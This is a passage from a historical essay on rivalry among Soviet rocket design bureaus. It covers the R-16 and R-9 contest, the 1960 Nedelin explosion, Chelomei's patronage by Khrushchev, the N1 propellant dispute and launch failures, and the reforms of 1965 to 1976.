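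Storable propellants would let a missile stand fueled and ready, but most were poisonous and corroded ordinary tanks, and the pair that Yangel used ignited on contact with each other. They also gave less thrust for each kilogram burned. This mattered a great deal to Korolev, who wanted to launch heavy spacecraft, while the military mostly wanted to launch quickly.

In August 1956 the Politburo's defense council decided to speed up work on ICBMs that did not use very cold propellants. That December the government let Yangel begin studying one, the R-16. But in April 1958, under heavy pressure from Korolev, the country's leading chief designers wrote to the VPK in support of the R-9, a new missile that used liquid oxygen.

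The following month Khrushchev asked Korolev about storable propellants. Korolev told him nobody could build an ICBM with them and offered the R-9 instead, which would weigh half as much as the R-7 and use high-speed pumps and extra-cold oxygen to shorten launch preparations. The next day Khrushchev asked Glushko, who said a storable ICBM was possible and recommended Yangel. When Korolev realized he might lose the contract, he offered to build a storable missile as well as the R-9, but Khrushchev cut him off.

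Khrushchev relied on advice from people with a stake in the decision, as Wilson had with Thor and Jupiter. Glushko had good technical reasons to prefer storable propellants, because his last attempt at a very powerful oxygen engine had ended in a series of explosions on the test stand. But he also wanted to be less dependent on Korolev, and the R-16 would use Glushko's engines.

The government approved the R-16 in August 1958 and the R-9 in May 1959. Korolev had asked to develop the R-9 with two engines, one from Glushko and one from another bureau, in case Glushko failed. The government would pay only for Glushko's. The two missiles therefore shared an engine supplier, as Thor and Jupiter did, and the R-9 had no backup for the part most likely to go wrong.

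Glushko ran the R-9's engine at a higher pressure than the R-7's engines, and vibrations tore it apart in ground tests. In November 1959 Korolev asked Brezhnev, who oversaw missiles for the party, to replace Glushko with Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer. Ustinov, by then chairman of the VPK, sided with Glushko. The same disagreement later split the N1 moon rocket program.

Yangel won the contest. NASA dates the R-16's entry into service to 1961 and the R-9's to 1965, and believes that Khrushchev now regarded Yangel as the country's best rocket builder. But the military had agreed to the R-9 only if Korolev could guarantee a fast launch, and this condition probably made it a better weapon. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, devised cheap oxygen storage and the fast pumps, which may have saved the project. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the R-16 still needed several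 hours of preparation instead of the 30 minutes Yangel had promised, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

### The explosion of October 24, 1960

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, chaired the commission in charge of testing the R-16, and Yangel was its technical manager. They hoped to give Khrushchev a successful launch by November 7, the anniversary of the revolution. In September Yangel sent the first missile to the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, now known as Baikonur, although many technical problems remained.

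According to RussianSpaceWeb's reconstruction, *Nedelin's disaster*, the crew fueled the missile on October 23 and soon found a leak of about 145 drops a minute, which managers decided to accept. Technicians then sent a command to burst the second-stage membranes that kept propellant out of the engine lines, but faults in the control panel caused first-stage membranes to burst instead. A few minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves, and an electrical power distributor failed.

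With its membranes burst, the missile could stay fueled for no more than two days. Draining it and taking it off the pad would have been safer, but the crew had no procedure for draining an R-16, and the corrosive propellants would have made this one unusable for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, later claimed that his team proposed draining it anyway and his superiors refused. In some accounts, Nedelin shouted that nobody would have a chance to do such things in a nuclear war. The crew replaced the valves and the power distributor while the missile was still fueled.

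By the next evening the crew was running several tests and preparations at the same time. After one test, a switch that started the missile's systems in sequence remained in the wrong position, and someone in the control bunker reset it. The missile's batteries were already on and the second stage's membranes had burst, so the switch opened a valve and started the second-stage engine as it moved back to zero. The engine burned into the full fuel tank below, and the missile exploded about half an hour before the scheduled launch, with at least 200 people around it.

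Nedelin, who had been sitting within 20 meters of the missile, died. Yangel survived because he had just left the pad to smoke. Two colleagues had joined him, and Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's engineers, wrote in his memoirs that they hoped to talk him into another delay.

An official list from October 28 named 74 people killed in the explosion. Sixteen of the injured died later and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. This is probably the best figure because it is based on names and hospital records. NASA gives 126 and notes that reports range from 92 to 165, though Siddiqi later wrote of nearly 90. NOVA Online gives at least 91, and The Space Review cites estimates from 60 to 150. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the official Soviet press published its first article about the explosion only in 1989.

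Brezhnev led the investigation. His commission blamed the control system's design and managers who had been too confident in the missile. It found that resetting the switch before turning on the batteries would have prevented the fire. Nobody was punished. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that the authorities thought the survivors had suffered enough by being there. The commission also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that tests could resume in November.

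### Rivalry or pressure from above?

The first official schedule had called for a launch by June 1961, so Yangel and Nedelin were trying to fly about eight months early. Rivalry may help explain why the missile was on the pad before it was ready. Yangel, who had wanted to build an ICBM for years, was eager to show Khrushchev what his bureau could do, and competition from other bureaus gave him more to prove.

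Korolev could not have beaten Yangel in the autumn of 1960, because the R-9's engines were still failing in ground tests. There is also no record of anyone citing the R-9 as a reason to keep the R-16 fueled. The evidence for political pressure is much more direct. Witnesses recalled that Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin on October 24, possibly from Khrushchev, asking when the missile would fly. Khrushchev had recently boasted at the United Nations that the Soviet Union was turning out strategic rockets "like sausages". This was untrue of ICBMs, and the R-16 was supposed to make the boast believable.

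As the customer's representative and chairman of the commission, Nedelin also had the authority to postpone the launch, and he should have stopped the work. Instead he broke the rule that unnecessary people should leave the area during fueling, and the range's officers could not enforce it against their own commander. He would have had the same reasons to hurry if Yangel's bureau had been the only missile bureau in the country. Pressure from above therefore explains the fatal decisions of the last two days better than rivalry does.

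Korolev's Vostok program, which was working at the same time to put the first person into orbit, offers a rough comparison. No other Soviet bureau was close to launching a person into orbit, but the Americans were, and the government had approved a human flight for December 1960. Nedelin also chaired the Vostok commission until his death. After two test flights failed in December, the commission gave up its revised date of February 1961.

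Vostok would carry a person, and Soviet prestige was at stake. This is a likelier reason for the delay than Korolev's lack of a close domestic competitor, though that might have made delaying easier. In a plan for the spacecraft signed in September 1960, Korolev and ten colleagues had warned that the missile industry's usual management practices would be inadequate because failure was unacceptable. This suggests that the industry had routinely tolerated failures in its missile tests.

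### Chelomei and the leader's son

In February 1953 Chelomei lost his design bureau to a rival, the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan. Mikoyan was working with Sergei Beria, whose father had run Stalin's secret police, and they pushed through a decision to end their competitors' projects. Chelomei had a bureau again by March 1958, when Khrushchev's son Sergei joined it as a deputy chief of the guidance systems department.

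The younger Khrushchev said that the move was his own idea. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* describes it as a calculated hire that gave Chelomei regular access to the Soviet leader. At a weapons display that September, a participant noticed that Nikita Khrushchev spent 50 minutes at Chelomei's stands and only ten on the missiles of Korolev, Yangel and all the other designers. Hiring the son doesn't fully explain this favor, because Khrushchev had already backed Chelomei's naval cruise missile in the mid-1950s, against the wishes of some defense officials.

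Ustinov disliked Chelomei as an intruder from the aviation industry, so Chelomei bypassed the VPK and took his proposals directly to Khrushchev. In April 1960, in Crimea, he showed Khrushchev plans for space factories and for an orbiting battle station armed with nuclear projectiles. Khrushchev seemed bored until Chelomei described the UR-200, a rocket that could launch satellites and also serve as an ICBM. Khrushchev thought it worth pursuing as a competitor to Korolev's R-9 and Yangel's R-16, although neither had flown yet.

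Chelomei then mentioned that he would need another bureau or factory. That October the government gave him Vladimir Myasishchev's bomber bureau, along with a large plant in Moscow, and ended Myasishchev's projects. One of Myasishchev's engineers believed this was revenge for the bureau finding basic flaws in a missile Chelomei had proposed. But Chelomei and Khrushchev had discussed the transfer months before that dispute.

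In February 1962 Chelomei proposed a much larger rocket, the UR-500, to carry a 30-megaton warhead, and the government approved it two months later. A single supporter at the top could evidently get a designer a decision much faster than the commission that was supposed to compare proposals. Depending on Khrushchev also left Chelomei vulnerable, and the government canceled the UR-200 after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

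### American progress as an argument

According to Siddiqi, each Soviet designer cited American superiority in some field and guaranteed that he alone could counter it. Korolev justified the R-9 by pointing to Titan I, an American ICBM with similar performance. Titan I was a convenient example because, like the R-9, it used liquid oxygen. Myasishchev and the Soviet Air Force promoted a small winged spacecraft as an answer to the US Air Force's Dyna-Soar.

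In July 1958 Korolev and a colleague, Mikhail Tikhonravov, sent the VPK a detailed plan for exploring space that did not cite a race with the United States as a justification. A year later the government had still not issued a decree on long-term goals. In January 1960 Khrushchev called for more work on space because he thought American plans were ambitious. By June the government had approved the very large rocket that became the N1.

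The draft decree for this rocket listed "space battle stations" among its uses. Korolev and his associates had added such military applications to win approval, and senior officers in the Strategic Missile Forces did not understand why they needed anything so powerful. Meanwhile, Soviet planners had interpreted statements by American officials, including Herbert York, who was now in charge of research at the Pentagon, as calls to put more weapons in space.

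Korolev later used the same argument directly against a competitor. In May 1964 he wrote to Brezhnev that the United States had already surpassed the Soviet Union in space and complained that Khrushchev had not kept his promises of support. He warned about American successes again in a letter the following year, and according to NASA, the first measure he recommended was to end all work on Chelomei's UR-500 and move the people and resources to his own N1.

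NASA thinks that Korolev was partly protecting his monopoly, but that his proposal also made some sense. The United States was pulling ahead, and one program would have been simpler than two. Officials therefore found his argument hard to judge. They could check some of his claims about the Americans, but could not determine from this whether his rocket was a better response than Chelomei's.

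## The N1 and the divided Soviet moon program, 1960–1974

A government decree of June 23, 1960, started work on the N1, the largest rocket the Soviet Union had yet attempted. According to Siddiqi, the rocket was meant chiefly to launch a "heavy interplanetary ship" rather than to go to the Moon. Chertok (2011), one of Korolev's deputies, recalls in his memoir *Rockets and People* that the decree called for a first version that could put 40 to 50 tons into orbit by 1963 and a larger one that could lift 60 to 80 tons by 1967. He calls these figures the designers' first mistake in the moon race, because they chose the biggest payload they dared to promise instead of working out what a landing and return flight would require.

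On August 3, 1964, a decree made a moon landing the N1's most important task, more than three years after President Kennedy set the same goal for the United States. By then Korolev had lost the country's best rocket engine maker, and Chelomei had his own moon project.

### The argument over propellants

Glushko had built the oxygen and kerosene engines of the R-7, but by the end of 1960 he wanted to work only with storable propellants, preferably nitrogen tetroxide as the oxidizer and UDMH, a toxic fuel. The military was ordering new ICBMs that used storable propellants, and Glushko won the contracts for all their large first-stage engines. If the N1 used similar engines, his bureau could serve both customers with one line of engines. In 1961 he offered the same engines to Korolev for the N1 and to Chelomei for a military rocket.

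Korolev insisted on oxygen and kerosene, but in March 1961 he funded both Glushko's storable-propellant engines and oxygen engines from Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer he had tried to bring into the R-9 project. Kuznetsov was at first a backup, but by the end of the year he was Korolev's first choice, even though his bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

The two chief designers were by then barely speaking. In the summer of 1960 a deputy minister, Lev Grishin, had brought them together in his office to settle their differences. Chertok, who was there, writes that they insulted each other so violently that Grishin and the other witnesses fled to the corridor and worried about a fistfight.

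In July 1962 Khrushchev had a commission of several dozen scientists, engineers and officers review the N1's design. Mstislav Keldysh, an applied mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, led the commission, which spent two weeks on the project. The argument over propellants centered on four issues.

The most important issue was efficiency, which engineers measure by specific impulse, the momentum a rocket gains from each unit of propellant it burns. Oxygen and kerosene had the higher specific impulse. Glushko replied that the oxygen tanks would need heavy insulation. He added that if Korolev's calculations still favored oxygen, the layout of the N1 must be at fault.

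The two sides also disagreed about cost, in rubles per ton:

| Propellant | Glushko | Korolev |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen | 41, before extra cooling | 110.2 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 79.6 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181.4 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,142.6 |

Glushko conceded that oxygen and kerosene were eight times cheaper on these figures, but argued that the cost of cooling and storing the oxygen would remove most of the difference. Korolev answered that his bureau had already developed the equipment to do this for the R-9. He estimated that oxygen engines would require an initial investment of 8.1 million rubles and 0.25 million for each later launch, against 18.9 million and 2 million for engines using storable propellants.

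Korolev pointed out that both of Glushko's storable propellants were poisonous. They also ignited on contact with each other, so every joint had to be very tight. Glushko said that nobody had been poisoned where crews followed the rules. He considered oxygen more dangerous because a single leak could cause an accident, while both of his propellants had to leak before they could explode.

Glushko's best arguments concerned the engines. Propellants that ignite on contact need no separate ignition system, which was an advantage in a rocket that had to start 24 engines at once. Large oxygen engines also suffered from combustion instability, rapid and strong pressure oscillations in the chamber that can destroy an engine. Such instability had wrecked Glushko's own large oxygen engines.

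Korolev answered the strongest objection by saying that Kuznetsov was building a different type of engine. A staged-combustion engine burns the gas that drives its pumps in the main chamber, where ordinary engines of the time wasted it. This makes better use of the propellant, and Korolev's engineers argued that it would also prevent the instability. But Kuznetsov's engine did not yet exist, Korolev's engineers had built only small engines of this type, and American engineers thought the design was beyond current technology.

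Both men also cited the United States, as Soviet designers usually did. Glushko said the Americans were abandoning oxygen in their missiles, while Korolev said 95 percent of American rocket engine work used it. Both claims were partly true, since the Americans wanted storable propellants for weapons and oxygen for space.

The commission voted unanimously for Kuznetsov's oxygen engines and accepted Korolev's cost figures over Glushko's. This procedure was better than Wilson's for Thor and Jupiter, where two of the three judges ran the competing programs. The Soviet rivals had to make their case to people who understood the subject, and most of the commission's reasoning still looks sound. Its decision rested on the assumption that Kuznetsov could learn to build large rocket engines in time.

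### Glushko refuses

Glushko refused to build oxygen engines for the N1. Other designers and senior officers tried to change his mind and failed. Khrushchev then invited Glushko and Korolev, the N1's chief designer, to his country house with their wives to reconcile the two men, but wrote in his memoirs that nothing came of it.

Siddiqi attributes Glushko's freedom to refuse partly to the prestige that chief designers had enjoyed since Sputnik. Glushko could also claim Khrushchev's support, and he told Korolev in one letter that he was developing powerful engines on the leader's "repeated, direct, and personal instruction". Above all, the armed forces needed him because his engines powered the new ICBMs, and that work would keep his bureau well funded whatever happened to the N1. Khrushchev could have threatened to take those contracts away, but that would have endangered the missile force,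 which he cared about most.

The commission had settled which propellants the N1 would use, but it could not make the losing side share its expertise. At a meeting of chief designers in June 1964, Glushko questioned the reliability of Kuznetsov's engines. Kuznetsov replied that he would be very grateful for Glushko's advice and the use of his test stands, but according to Chertok, Glushko did not answer.

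Glushko had meanwhile kept looking for a rocket to replace the N1. He offered his unused engines to Yangel for a large rocket called the R-56. In late 1964 he raised the propellant question again, and Keldysh told him that the arguments were "just a waste of time". A review in early 1965 rejected his proposal to redesign the N1 around his engines, so he turned to Chelomei.

### Two ways to the Moon

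Chelomei's UR-500 was much smaller than the N1 and could not land anyone on the Moon, but with extra stages it could send a small spacecraft around the Moon and back. By 1964 Chelomei was designing such a craft, the LK-1, while Korolev prepared for a landing.

The UR-500 also hindered a sensible plan for testing the N1. In 1962 Korolev's bureau proposed starting with the N11, a smaller rocket made from the N1's second and third stages. It would have carried about 25 tons into orbit and tested both stages in flight before the N1's enormous first stage flew. The Keldysh commission did not back the N11, and Chertok says one reason was the decision to develop the UR-500, which would do much the same job. The Americans tested more gradually, flying the smaller Saturn I and IB before the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

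In the summer of 1965 the government had a chance to combine the two moon projects. Korolev wanted to end the UR-500, fly a crew around the Moon in 1967 using the N1's upper stages, and land in 1968. At a meeting on August 26, Leonid Smirnov, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, criticized both bureaus and told Korolev and Chelomei to unify their spacecraft. A working commission then visited each of them in early September. According to NASA, Chelomei's deputies had wooden models of the LK-1 to show, while Korolev's factory had at least ten metal models of Soyuz, the spacecraft he was developing for Earth orbit, with dozens of technicians working on them.

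Under the compromise decree of October 25, Chelomei had to abandon the LK-1 but kept his rocket, and Korolev's bureau would build a stripped-down Soyuz to fly on it. The landing remained a separate program using the N1. NASA compares this to the United States running two moon programs in parallel with different rockets and spacecraft.

Political timing explains much of this choice. A landing was impossible by November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, but a flight around the Moon looked feasible if the designers used the UR-500, which was already flying. The arrangement also helped the landing program a little, because the spacecraft would use a rocket stage that the N1 needed later.

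The decree shows that the government could end a project when it wanted to. Chelomei appealed to Keldysh but then gave up the LK-1, probably in part because he still had the UR-500 to build. But the government never got a Soviet crew around the Moon, and in December 1968 the American Apollo 8 carried three astronauts into lunar orbit.

Friendship, as well as rivalry, influenced these decisions. For the new spacecraft, Korolev chose a guidance system from Nikolai Pilyugin, a friend who had supported him over the N1. Korolev's own engineers had a lighter design and warned that Pilyugin's would delay the project by two or three years.

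With the flight around the Moon settled, Chelomei and Glushko sought the landing mission. They proposed the UR-700, a giant rocket whose Glushko engines would burn storable propellants, and promised that it could beat the Americans. The government funded the UR-700 even though more than 500 organizations were already working on the N1, then dropped the proposal in 1968. But Chertok recalls Pilyugin complaining in 1969 that Chelomei was again offering the UR-700 in place of the N1. On June 30 of that year, three days before the N1's second launch, the minister in charge of the space industry ordered Chelomei to design an expedition to Mars using an enlarged UR-700.

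### A bigger rocket with fewer tests

Korolev first planned to use three N1 launches for each landing. The rockets would have carried the parts of a 200-ton craft into Earth orbit for crews to assemble, leaving a comfortable weight margin. Chertok blames the combined opposition of Chelomei, Glushko, Yangel and the Defense Ministry for Korolev's switch to a single launch. Korolev told Chertok in 1964 that critics would always call three launches complicated, unreliable and expensive compared with the American plan, which needed one.

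A single launch required a more powerful rocket, so the designers raised the N1's payload from 75 tons to about 93, partly by adding six engines to the 24 on the first stage. Its liftoff weight grew from 2,200 tons to 2,820. Even so, only one cosmonaut could land, while a second waited in lunar orbit. The Saturn V could carry more because its upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which is more efficient than kerosene. Soviet engine designers had not produced a large hydrogen engine, and Keldysh reproached Glushko for this in 1964.

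Leonid Voskresensky, who ran testing for Korolev, wanted a stand for firing the whole first stage with all its engines. The stage was too large to move by rail, ship or air, so the stand would have to be near the launch site, where workers would assemble the rocket. He estimated that the stand would cost 100 million rubles and take three to four years to build, and that no tests could start before 1968. Korolev agreed to remove the stand from a government decree in 1962. In December 1964 he told Chertok that they had no right to ask for it if they wanted the N1 at all.

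This is the clearest case of a Soviet designer cutting a major test. Korolev gave money and time as his reasons and did not mention a competitor, but his competitors had helped to make money scarce. According to Chertok, the leadership received cost estimates that were too low because officials had advised against frightening the Politburo with many billions of rubles. With higher estimates, he wrote, Chelomei and Yangel would have argued that their own rockets were much cheaper. In early 1969 Vasily Mishin, who had succeeded Korolev, complained that he had no money for test facilities. A senior party official replied that the ministry had received a lot of money to build Chelomei's facilities and asked why Mishin could not use them.

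Kuznetsov had similar trouble testing his engines. Siddiqi writes that Glushko's ICBM engines took up most of the country's main engine-testing site, and that money for Kuznetsov's test facilities was scarce and came late. Here the link from rivalry to inadequate testing is fairly direct, because Glushko would have had a reason to make room for the N1's engines if he had been building them too. However, the military would have wanted priority for ICBM engines in any case.

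The engineers did fire the upper stages on the ground, a full-scale second stage once and a third stage three times. Other tests came late or in the wrong order. Factories delivered instruments for the flight rockets long before those for the test stands. The stand for testing the complete electrical system was not ready in time, so engineers took the first flight rocket out to the launch pad, tested its systems there and brought it back for more work.

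### The four launches

The first N1 flew on February 21, 1969. Its monitoring system, KORD, was meant to shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it, to keep the thrust balanced. At liftoff, electrical interference from the explosive charges that opened the engine valves made KORD falsely register engine 12 as running too fast. KORD shut down engines 12 and 24, and the rocket flew on with the other 28. Vibration then broke two small pipes, and hot gas and kerosene escaped, mixed and caught fire. After 68 seconds the fire burned through the insulation on the electrical cables. Stray current reached KORD, which shut down all the remaining engines, and the rocket crashed 52 kilometers from the pad.

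Chertok's department had designed KORD, and he led the inquiry into its part in the failure. He considered the accident a logical result of saving money on the first-stage test stand. He had an interest in blaming something other than KORD, but he is probably right. A full firing on the ground would have shaken the pipes in much the same way and exposed KORD to the interference from a real start.

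The second N1 took off late on July 3, 1969, thirteen days before Apollo 11 launched. Engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before liftoff. The rocket rose about 200 meters as all but one of its engines shut down. The remaining engine tipped it over, and it fell back onto the launch site 23 seconds into the flight. Nobody was hurt, but the launch site's designer, Vladimir Barmin, expected repairs to take at least a year. The leading explanation was that a piece of metal had got into the engine's oxygen pump. A ground test might have exposed how vulnerable the pump was, but if the metal was a stray object in one engine, a successful test of another stage would not have shown that this one was safe.

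After this, the engineers changed the controls so that the engines could not shut down while the rocket was near the pad. The third N1 flew on June 27, 1971. The exhaust from its 30 engines interacted and twisted the rocket around its long axis with more force than its small steering nozzles could resist. The structure began to break up after about 48 seconds. The failure came from the way the designers had arranged so many engines, and had little to do with Kuznetsov's inexperience, since all the engines were running. Testing the stage on a stand might not have shown how the airflow would behave in flight.

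The fourth launch, on November 23, 1972, came closest to success. At about 90 seconds the six central engines shut down as planned. The sudden stop probably sent a pressure surge through the propellant lines, which burst and started a fire. The rocket exploded at 107 seconds, shortly before the first stage was due to separate. Engineers could have tested this shutdown in a full-stage firing, so Voskresensky's stand would have had a good chance of preventing this accident, as well as the first.

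The N1 never flew again. The government suspended the program in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of what had been Korolev's bureau.

### Rivalry and the other causes

Siddiqi argues that the commission's July 1962 decision split the space program into two camps and eventually doomed the N1. Korolev's camp had an innovative engine that no institution backed, and the armed forces backed Glushko's conservative one. Chertok agrees that Glushko made a big mistake by refusing to develop powerful oxygen engines in the early 1960s, but doesn't accept that vanity was the reason. He worked for Korolev for twenty years and later for Glushko, and he also blames his own side for the payload error and for giving up the test stand. The two accounts are not wholly independent, because Siddiqi edited the English edition of Chertok's memoir.

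Siddiqi's argument is strongest on the engines and weaker on the rocket as a whole. Glushko said in 1964 that his engine would have been ready for the N1, but it had a thrust of 150 tons, the same as Kuznetsov's. An N1 built around it would still have needed a large cluster of engines, with no stand for testing them together. A crash would also have been more dangerous because of the engine's storable propellants. Chertok once asked Chelomei what would happen if a giant rocket full of such propellants crashed near its pad, and suggested that the area would be a dead zone for 15 to 20 years. By contrast, people could rebuild the site after the N1 crash of July 1969.

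The late start mattered a great deal. In August 1964 the Soviet government committed itself to a landing, which it officially expected in 1967 or 1968. Valery Kalmykov, the minister responsible for radio electronics, had already told Chertok that the work needed six or seven years. A decree in June 1964 had moved the first test flight from 1965 to 1966, and one chief designer compared the delay to docking a dog's tail a little at a time so that it would hurt less. The landing dates came from the leadership and from the designers' own promises, and everyone involved knew they were unrealistic.

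The armed forces, which paid for much of the space program, did not want the N1. In September 1960 a general in charge of buying missiles asked what military use a 75-ton spacecraft could have, and nobody gave him a convincing answer. By the spring of 1964 the Defense Ministry had almost stopped paying for construction at the N1's launch site. Andrei Grechko, who became defense minister in 1967, told one official who asked for help that he opposed flights to the Moon and would provide neither people nor money. This indifference would have hurt the N1 even if Korolev had had no rivals. It also made the rivalry worse, because Glushko and Chelomei could offer the military something it wanted.

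The two countries' spending is hard to compare because the ruble had no market exchange rate. In 1989, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* put the cost of the landing program at 4.5 billion rubles, and Chertok puts Apollo's at about 25 billion dollars. The difference in testing is easier to see. Before sending a crew up on the Saturn V, NASA flew it twice without one and tried parts of the system on smaller rockets. Chertok writes that Soviet industry could not afford the Americans' methods of testing for reliability.

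The N1 lost its most effective advocate when Korolev died in January 1966. His successor, Mishin, had less influence with ministers. Had Korolev lived, he might have got more money for the rocket and, after the first failures, insisted on better ground tests. But the N1's main weaknesses date from his lifetime, because he had already chosen Kuznetsov's engines, accepted the single launch and given up the test stand.

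Because of rivalry, the N1 program lost the country's most experienced engine bureau, good access to test stands and probably the chance to fly its upper stages first on a smaller rocket. With all three, the N1 would have had a better chance of working by the early 1970s, but it would still have been very unlikely to reach the Moon before Apollo 11.

Kuznetsov's engineers kept working after the cancellation and produced an engine certified for flight. About 150 of these engines stayed in storage for nearly two decades, and in the 1990s an American company bought three dozen. Two of them powered the first Antares rocket in 2013. In October 2014 another Antares failed seconds after liftoff when an oxygen pump in one of the old engines exploded. The storable-propellant engines that Glushko had offered for the N1 went into Chelomei's UR-500, which became the Proton, one of the most heavily used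 Soviet rockets.

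## Soviet attempts to end the rivalry, 1965–1976

Until 1965 Korolev worked under the State Committee for Defense Technology and Chelomei under its counterpart for aviation. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, his successors put both men under one minister. They then restricted how chief designers could approach the Kremlin, and in 1974 they merged Glushko's organization with the bureau Korolev had founded.

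### One minister for rockets

The first Soviet rocket builders worked under several ministries. According to *The Industrial Space Organization in Soviet Union-Russia (from the beginning till now)*, Glushko's engine bureau came under the aircraft industry, the guidance designers under the electrical industry, and the gyroscope makers under shipbuilding. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Sergei Zverev, the head of the defense technology committee, began planning a separate space ministry in 1963.

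On March 2, 1965, the new leadership created the vaguely named Ministry of General Machine Building to build missiles and spacecraft. It took over Korolev's, Chelomei's and Glushko's bureaus, along with the main designers of guidance systems, gyroscopes and launch sites. Some important suppliers stayed outside it. Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose engines would power the N1 moon rocket, remained in the aviation ministry, so the rocket still depended on two ministers. The electronics industry also stayed independent, and NASA quotes a former deputy minister who blamed this for Soviet space electronics falling behind American ones.

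The first minister, Sergei Afanasyev, had once worked for Ustinov but had since aligned himself with Andrei Grechko, then a deputy defense minister. NASA thinks the leadership chose him partly to check Ustinov's hold on the defense industry. Khrushchev's successors did not want any one official to have as much power as he had, so they split authority over missiles and space among several men, including Afanasyev, Ustinov and Smirnov, who ran the VPK. A chief designer who failed to persuade one of them could therefore appeal to another.

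The ministry did help rivals work together once the leadership had told them what to build. The October 1965 compromise on the flight around the Moon left open whose upper stage would send the spacecraft out of Earth orbit. Engineers from both bureaus compared the two candidates and recommended Korolev's. On December 13, according to NASA, Korolev and Chelomei signed an agreement to use it, less than four months after Smirnov ordered them to unify their work.

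But the reform left the competing bureaus intact, and their minister, Afanasyev, did not always want them to stop competing. In 1969, while the N1 was still in flight tests, he ordered a Mars design from Chelomei.

### Paper before patrons

In 1966 the VPK tried to stop designers from taking proposals straight to the top leaders, as Chelomei had done with Khrushchev. A new rule required anyone proposing a weapon to circulate an "advance plan", a detailed technical case for it, before talking to those leaders. Designers had written such plans before, so the main change was that experts would see a proposal before a leader had committed himself to it.

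According to an official history of the Soviet defense industry, which Siddiqi quotes, the rule "played a large role" in eliminating excessive spending on new technologies. This evidence is weak because the statement comes from a chapter on military aviation, so it may not apply to missiles, and because it gives officials credit for their own reform.

Judging by the UR-700, the rule did little to stop duplication in the space program. Keldysh reviewed the preliminary designs for this giant rocket and recommended only more preliminary research. On November 17, 1967, the government approved another year of work, although the rocket was expected to take six or seven years to complete and Chelomei by then had little hope of beating the Americans to the Moon. Glushko's team test-fired the rocket's engine 27 times between October 1967 and July 1969, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The last of these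 firings came after the government had dropped the rocket in 1968.

A large bureau could easily produce the required paperwork. Chelomei's plan for his earlier moon ship, the LK-1, had filled 78 volumes, even though the visiting commission found only wooden models. The rule could expose a poorly developed idea, but when two bureaus produced respectable plans, someone still had to choose between them.

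### The "little civil war"

In the late 1960s, Yangel and Chelomei fought over the next generation of ICBMs in a dispute that Soviet insiders called the "little civil war". Chelomei's UR-100 was already the most numerous Soviet ICBM. He first proposed an improved version that would fit the existing silos and add warheads cheaply. Yangel proposed the MR UR-100, which carried four warheads and needed new, much stronger silos. It cost more, but it was more likely to survive an American attack and be available for retaliation. Chelomei then offered a new missile, the UR-100N, with six warheads.

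The two designers therefore disagreed about strategy as well as contracts, much as the US Navy and Air Force had over Polaris. Senior officials also took sides. Ustinov, who had long disliked Chelomei, supported Yangel. So did Smirnov, who had spent nine years running the Dnepropetrovsk factory that built Yangel's missiles. Grechko, by now defense minister, supported Chelomei, as did Afanasyev, the minister who managed both bureaus and answered to Smirnov's commission.

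On August 28, 1969, the Defense Council, the leadership's committee on military policy, met at a former dacha of Stalin's in Crimea. Ignatyev (2021), a veteran of Ukraine's space industry, describes the session as essentially an argument between the two chief designers over how the missile force should develop. Brezhnev could not decide between them, so he eventually funded both the MR UR-100 and the UR-100N.

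Siddiqi calls the overlap between Yangel's and Chelomei's missiles the most striking case of redundancy among the Soviet design bureaus and says it wasted billions of rubles. At their peak in the 1980s, about 150 of Yangel's missiles and 360 of Chelomei's were in silos. Developing both would have made sense in case one failed, but that does not explain why the government then deployed both in large numbers. Eisenhower's government had also deployed both Thor and Jupiter, on a smaller scale.

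Khrushchev had handled a similar contest very differently. On September 24, 1964, he watched launches of Chelomei's UR-200 and Yangel's R-36 at the test range. He then decided to end the UR-200, according to RussianSpaceWeb, although it was formally cancelled only after he lost power. His son Sergei still wondered decades later why his father had preferred the R-36.

Brezhnev had the same legal power to choose as Khrushchev, but using it was riskier for him. His colleagues had removed Khrushchev partly for making decisions on his own, and choosing either missile would have humiliated a defense minister or a powerful party secretary. The missile force also had plenty of money, so funding both was the easiest way to avoid a dispute. The 1965 reform had put the two bureaus in one ministry, but it had also helped create a leadership that found it hard to refuse either one.

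### Glushko takes over Korolev's bureau

By 1974 the N1 had failed four times and the Americans had stopped going to the Moon. In early May, Ustinov called a small group to his office to decide the rocket's future. He invited ministers, party officials and Keldysh, but none of the N1's designers. Chertok's account of the meeting is based on the recollections of Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the ministry's main research institute.

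Keldysh said he had no serious scientific program that would justify paying for such a large rocket. Everyone except Mozzhorin agreed to close the project. He wanted to fly the next N1 because it had new engines. Ustinov asked whether he could guarantee success, and Mozzhorin replied that only an insurance policy gave full guarantees. The next morning Afanasyev, who had voted with the majority, telephoned Mozzhorin to tell him he had said the right thing. If Mozzhorin remembered this correctly, the officials agreed less than their vote suggested.

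Later that month the government dismissed Mishin, combined Korolev's old bureau with Glushko's engine organization to form NPO Energia, and put Glushko in charge. On June 24 Glushko asked Boris Dorofeyev, the N1's chief designer, to draft an order ending work on the rocket. Dorofeyev refused, so Glushko wrote and signed it himself without consulting the other chief designers. Chertok says no other manager at the bureau openly disobeyed. Several of Mishin's former deputies, including Chertok, had decided it was better to help their new chief than to oppose him.

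Officials were slower to end the N1 program formally. Doing so would have required them to explain the decision, write off some five billion rubles by Chertok's estimate, and perhaps name the people responsible. Military engineers at the launch site wrote to a party congress asking for permission to fly the three rockets they said were ready, but party officials kept the letter from the delegates. The government formally abandoned the N1 in 1976.

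### Why Glushko changed his mind about oxygen

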